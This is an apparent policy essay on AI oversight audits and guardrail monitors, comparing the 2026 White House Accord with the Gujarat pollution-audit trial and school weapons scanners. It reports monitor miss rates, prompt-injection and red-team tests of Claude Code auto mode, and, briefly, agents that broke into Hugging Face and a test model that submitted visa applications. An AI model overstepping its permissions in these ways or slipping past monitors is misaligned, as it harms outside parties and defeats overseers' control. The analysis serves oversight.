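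Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, and the rest kept hiring auditors in the usual way.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. The auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, so a plant couldn't reward a favorable report or withhold payment for an unfavorable one. Independent engineers also revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the engineers'.

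The usual system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest people.

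The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the usual system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old rules. The improvement is modest, but it is a reduction in actual harm, which hardly any study of safety technology has shown.

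The trial tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In the inequality above, random assignment and central payment removed most of what an auditor could lose by being honest, while repeat visits raised the chance that a false report would be exposed. Better reports also wouldn't have reduced pollution unless plants risked penalties from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

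AI is harder to audit than factory emissions, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading, while two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This makes lenient reports harder to detect, so auditors who depend on their clients are probably a bigger problem in AI than they were in Gujarat. Many parts of an AI audit are still easy to repeat, such as checking whether a monitor covered a given group of agents or whether somebody investigated its alerts.

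### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which closely follows the text of the two-page agreement, describes four layers. Each company will run internal controls on its models, set up a team to check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

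The accord left out the dates, which followed in December. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company is also to announce a roadmap for its technical controls by that day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

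Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai adds that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. So a firm that helped a company design its controls could also audit them.

The terms also don't specify what auditors may see. Auditors assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company largely decides what it intends. Suppose a company intends its monitor to cover only the agents that write code for its staff. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended while thousands of other agents run unmonitored in a hacking test. A good auditor would object, because the accord also requires companies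 to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, but the company can try to narrow the audit's scope in response. The company may also be hiring its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due.

The auditors report to the board committee. The accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. After a bad finding, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. There is no fine, no duty to tell the government and no requirement to hold back a model in the meantime. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

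The table compares the accord with New York's law and the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who rechecks the work | Who receives the result | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's vendor | Nobody routinely | The public, in summary | No required action |
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | Nobody routinely | The regulator | Possible penalties |
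| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment; a central fund pays | Independent engineers, at random | The regulator | Possible penalties |
| White House Accord | The company | No one specified | A committee of the company's board | The company is to fix the problem |

On paper, the accord's audits have fewer safeguards than the pollution audits that failed in Gujarat, where a regulator at least received the reports. The companies could do much better than the accord requires by choosing a demanding auditor, allowing a wide scope and publishing the report, and any company that did so would put pressure on the other five. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders examine and publish on embarrassing matters before. Investors and large customers may also ask to see the reports. No audit under the accord has come out yet, so predictions about their quality are inferences from the accord's terms and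 from other industries.

Some auditors would welcome stricter rules. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, independent checks on their quality, and reports that state what they left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument is sound, because a thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, and a buyer who only needs to say it hired an auditor will tend to choose the cheaper one. Established firms may also benefit, however, if strict qualifications keep out new competitors.

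Brundage and colleagues go further than either. They propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to audit the AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

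One way to do that would be to adapt Gujarat's system. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a lottery could assign each an auditor from an approved list. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do this work, and some of them already consult for the companies or receive free access from them. Even with only three qualified auditors, a lottery would prevent a company from dropping one for a bad report.

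### Should weak audits come first?

The accord's defenders can argue that every strict inspection system started out weak. Few people know how to audit an AI company, and they can only learn by doing it. A first audit also forces a company to work out how to let outsiders read sensitive records safely, which makes the next audit easier. Even a shallow audit can catch a simple mistake. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in June which agents its monitor didn't cover, the answer might have prevented much of what happened in July.

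Aviation developed roughly in this way. American aviation industry leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought planes would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. The government tightened those standards considerably after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. The accord could develop similarly, since its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its terms into law.

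Weak audits can make stronger ones seem unnecessary. A company can answer its critics by pointing to its auditor, and a legislator can say that the problem is being handled. Customers may take a narrow finding as approval of the whole system. Auditors who make a living from cursory checks also have a reason to oppose more thorough ones.

Gujarat's plants had filed false reports for more than a decade before anyone measured how false they were. New York's law was in force for over two years before the comptroller showed how poorly the city enforced it. Aviation is also a less comforting example than it seems, because 30 years and many deaths separated the first federal rules from the stricter ones. The United States began requiring approval before new medicines could be sold only after a toxic one killed more than 100 people in 1937.

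None of these cases can show that weak audits caused the delay, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Gujarat might have had no audits at all, which would have left the researchers nothing to improve. A weak audit is probably better than none if somebody regularly checks how weak it is. In both Gujarat and New York, people discovered how bad the audits or their enforcement were only when a second team repeated the checks.

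The companies could add repeat audits to the accord without waiting for a law. A second auditor, chosen by the government or by lottery, could repeat a random tenth of each audit and publish how often the two disagreed. If the first auditors had missed half of the problems in that sample, Congress would have a good reason to replace the voluntary system before a disaster exposed the failure.

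## Which lessons from schools carry over to AI oversight tools?

The lessons from schools apply mainly to audits and to AI tools that guard against rare disasters. They apply much less to tools that catch everyday failures such as data leaks, because a company can often find out for itself how well those tools work. There is little direct evidence about how AI buyers behave, so the table compares the conditions they face with those schools face.

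| Condition | Weapons detection in schools | AI tools for everyday failures | AI tools for rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare is the harm? | About one school in 2,750 has a shooting each year | Large users can expect several cases a year | Few or no known cases |
| Can the buyer see results? | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
| How expert is the buyer? | Seldom | Varies from small shops to banks with their own security engineers | Expertise is concentrated in a few AI developers |
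| Who suffers if the tool fails? | Students and staff | Often the buyer, sometimes its customers | Often outsiders |
| What does testing cost? | Planting weapons is cheap, but measuring the effect on shootings is nearly impossible | Little | Invented cases cost little, but may not resemble a real disaster |
| How fast do products and threats change? | Usually over years | Over weeks or months | Over weeks or months |
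| How hard is it to leave? | Hard, because contracts can run for four years | Easier, unless the tool is part of a bundle | Similar, though a company can drop a strict auditor too easily |

### How often things go wrong, and what the buyer sees

If OpenAI's monitor covered 20 million coding sessions, its roughly 1,000 moderate alerts amount to one per 20,000 sessions. Even if only a tenth of those alerts were real problems, a company that ran a million sessions a year could expect about five real problems a year. By contrast, an average school would wait thousands of years for a shooting. A problem is very unlikely in any one session, but an AI system can run far more sessions than a district has schools.

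According to AINews, however, the monitor's highest alert level is for rare, high-stakes misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, and the monitor never used it in those sessions. A buyer who wants protection from such misbehaviour has as few cases to learn from as a school principal who wants protection from a disaster at school.

Even when failures are common, a tool that intervenes often can look more useful than it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor checks potentially risky actions and can block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work".

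It might be, but false alarms could produce the same figure. In an earlier test, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto would have to check what the monitor blocked to know whether it prevented any harm.

### Testing is much cheaper

Unlike a school buying a new scanner, a company can test a new AI monitor on last year's logs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 10,000 stored actions from employees' sessions, which produced the 0.4% false-alarm rate. In other tests, the monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

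Anthropic had so few real cases because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to record it. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The real and artificial cases covered different kinds of harm, so the difference in miss rates doesn't prove that artificial tests are too easy. But someone testing a tool against catastrophes may have no real cases, and catching invented disasters isn't enough to show that the tool will catch a real one.

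AI companies can also run experiments that would be very hard to run in a school. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in which an agent kept asking for permission to act. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result is more useful than a detection rate alone because it compares the monitor with human review, which a company might otherwise rely on.

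Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring effectiveness than any guardrail benchmark does. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product. A large customer could settle whether the mode caused the difference by assigning it at random.

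### Expert buyers and other people's losses

Some AI buyers employ engineers who can test oversight tools, while few school districts employ anyone who can evaluate a scanner. But having experts doesn't guarantee that a buyer will test a tool or use it properly. OpenAI has as much AI expertise as any company, yet its monitor wasn't running on the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Companies without such experts need somebody else's results. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let businesses and government agencies rely on shared assessments instead of evaluating the most advanced systems themselves. That would help if the shared audit were good, but a bad one would mislead everyone who relied on it.

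A company whose agent deletes its own database suffers the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to want a tool that works. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by another company's agents, and much of the harm from a biased hiring tool falls on job applicants. In these cases, a manager may care more about showing that the company had a monitor than about how much the monitor catches, as in the blame-avoidance model described earlier.

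### Faster change and shared failures

A test of an AI tool can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could trick coding agents into harmful actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a similar mode. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that a new version OpenAI had released the previous week could change them.

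Rapid change also lets vendors fix faults quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then improved the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had not shared. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. By contrast, the Utica school district was still using scanners in 2025 that it had wanted to replace since a stabbing in 2022.

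One AI tool may serve thousands of companies, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world in July 2024. Customers of the same guardrail may also share a blind spot. A hacker who finds a way past the guardrail can try it on all of them the same day, whereas a student who gets past a school's scanner can use the trick at one school.

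### Leaving is often easier

On a 2025 earnings call, Evolv described a four-year subscription term for its scanners. Replacing an AI guardrail, by contrast, can be as simple as sending messages to a different service, and there are many alternatives. Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing agents in November 2026, 42 of them open source.

Dropping a guardrail gets harder when it comes with a larger security platform or when staff have spent months adjusting its rules. For audits, it is a drawback if clients can easily leave, because that weakens strict auditors.

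### What these conditions predict

The first four predictions in the table concern audits and tools against rare disasters, where conditions most resemble those in schools, and the last two concern everyday failures. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but stating them now makes it harder to explain away a wrong prediction. The end of 2028 would be a reasonable time to check them.

| Prediction | Sign to look for | What would refute it |
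|---|---|---|
| Purchases jump after publicised incidents, whatever the tests show | Sales rise unusually fast for two quarters, including for tools with poor results | No jump, or one mainly for tools that test well |
| Legal wording comes to match particular products | Laws or tenders list features that only one or two vendors offer | Most set detection and false-alarm rates that any vendor may try to meet |
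| Certificates spread faster than outcome data | Many more companies hold AI certificates than publish miss rates or incident counts | Most certified companies publish both |
| Few buyers leave after bad findings | At least 90% stay for a year | More than a quarter leave within a year |
| Buyers of tools for everyday failures follow test results | Tools with better independent results gain customers | Sales and results remain unrelated |
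| Vendors reduce false alarms at the cost of more misses | New versions block less harmless activity but miss more harm | Both rates usually fall, or most buyers choose stricter settings |

### Early evidence on rare disasters and audits

A buyer who has never had a disaster has to learn about disasters from the news. A publicised incident also increases the blame a manager can expect for having no protection, while a test result that few people read affects that blame much less.

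So far, the evidence that incidents cause purchases is weak. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) described demand as "surging" on 2 July, days before the Hugging Face break-in. Zorz reports that investment in security start-ups rose about 50% in the third quarter, when the break-in happened. But the money went to fewer companies, and investors were already looking for AI products. People in the industry told 定焦One that a compulsory certificate, as well as real losses, could get Chinese companies to buy on a large scale.

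Incidents seem to have influenced sellers and officials more clearly. Alspach noted in CRN's November list of AI security tools that the industry had focused heavily on unwanted AI behaviour like that of the year's "rogue" agents. An Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

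Legislators may adopt wording that matches a vendor's product because they have to describe a technology they don't know well, and the vendor has a description ready. This happened with gun detection in Kansas. In the clearest federal example for AI, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) instead encourages agencies to specify the results they need and avoid overly limiting requirements. State legislatures, where the gun-detection wording appeared, would be a better place to test whether AI laws will come to match products.

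Certificates should spread quickly because a customer can ask for one on a form, while a miss rate takes work to measure and may embarrass the company. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* calls ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, the new "SOC 2 for AI companies". SOC 2 is a widely used report on how a company protects customers' data. Sacra names Microsoft, Anthropic, the consulting firm BCG and the software company UiPath among those getting the AI certificate. It is harder to get companies to adopt more thorough assessments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tested a prototype for outside reviews of AI systems and found that companies currently lack incentives to undertake them.

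But outcome data is growing too. Anthropic has published its monitor's miss rates, and in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. Both developers have unusual amounts of data and public attention, so the prediction depends more on what the many ordinary certified companies do.

Certification can also spread without much checking. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that helped companies get certified, of fabricating evidence and using audit firms that approved reports without proper review. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates could be liable. The allegations concern older security standards, but Delve's listing on AWS also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

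AI buyers may stay after bad findings for the same reasons as Evolv's school customers, such as the cost of switching. CrowdStrike (2025) still reported 97% gross retention after its faulty update, meaning it lost only about 3% of its existing subscription revenue over a year. However, Latka reports that net retention, which includes extra purchases by existing customers, fell from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025. Many customers apparently stayed but bought less than they otherwise would have. That could be sensible, since the update didn't show that CrowdStrike's software was bad at detecting attacks.

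At least one Delve customer did leave. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, would get recertified through a competitor and look for independent auditors. A certificate is useless once customers stop believing it, whereas a school can keep using a scanner after bad publicity. Buyers may therefore abandon discredited auditors more readily than discredited detectors, and the prediction could be wrong for audits.

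### Early evidence on everyday failures

Test results will probably matter more for tools that guard against data leaks and similar failures, because buyers can run cheap trials and often bear the cost of failures. This is probably where AI buyers will differ most from schools. The prediction could still be wrong, since most employers don't measure whether phishing training works, even though they easily could.

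Independent results are also scarce. Agent Security Index checks its listings against the vendors' own websites, and in November it listed the laboratory result for Lakera Guard, one of the better-known guardrails, as "pending". With so few results for buyers to follow, this prediction is mostly untested for now.

Vendors have a reason to prefer misses to false alarms, because users complain about a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss. For example, the monitor in Anthropic's auto mode runs a quick, cautious check, then a second check on anything flagged by the first. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%. This may well be the right choice, because people will switch off a monitor that keeps them from working. Anthropic also published both rates, so customers could judge the trade-off for themselves.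 The danger is greater when a vendor publishes only its false-alarm rate.

### Purchase terms that would make evidence count

A buyer can put many of these lessons into the contract. Memo 25-22 is a useful model because it already binds most federal agencies when they buy AI, though they may not fully comply. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since about October 2025, but exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common products with some AI built in.

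**Buyers can test tools on their own data.** The memo tells agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. Their independent evaluations must use data that the vendor can't access and that resembles real use as closely as possible. A bank could run several guardrails on 10,000 stored conversations and count how many harmless ones each blocks. If a tool blocked 40 harmless ones, the bank could expect about 200 false alarms a day from 50,000 daily conversations, and decide whether its staff could handle them.

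The buyer should choose the measures before seeing the scores. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulates a market for AI systems, notes that a low-quality system can still have a high accuracy score, which gives its seller a reason to advertise that score.

**Planted test cases, before and after purchase.** The bank could add a few hundred invented leaks to the stored conversations and keep some of them secret for later tests, as Apollo did. The memo requires contracts to let agencies test regularly, and suggests testing every quarter or twice a year. If the tool changes more often than that, the buyer should also test after each major update to the tool or the AI model it monitors. The memo encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one misses the agreed standard.

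**The right to publish results.** Under the memo, contracts cannot stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. That is weaker than a right to publish, because a city considering the same product might never hear about a failed federal test. A better clause would let any buyer publish detection and false-alarm rates but withhold details that would help an attacker.

**Exit terms.** The memo requires protections against dependence on one vendor, such as the ability to move data and models elsewhere. It also calls for agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Evolv's school customers got a right to cancel only after the FTC intervened. An AI buyer could ask for the right to cancel without penalty if a tool fails two agreed tests in a row. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask what happens if another company acquires the vendor, which is common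 in this market.

**Shared incident reports.** When one customer discovers that a guardrail misses a certain attack, the others need to know. A contract could require the vendor to warn them all within three days, without naming the affected company. The White House task force told AI companies in October to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but reports to the government help buyers only if somebody passes on the useful parts.

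A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it could buy through an industry group that negotiates one contract and runs one set of tests for all its members. The federal government is trying a limited version of this by building a shared online collection of contract clauses, prices and other purchasing resources for its own agencies. Opening the useful parts to states, cities and school districts would cost little, and they would not have to start with the vendor's draft.
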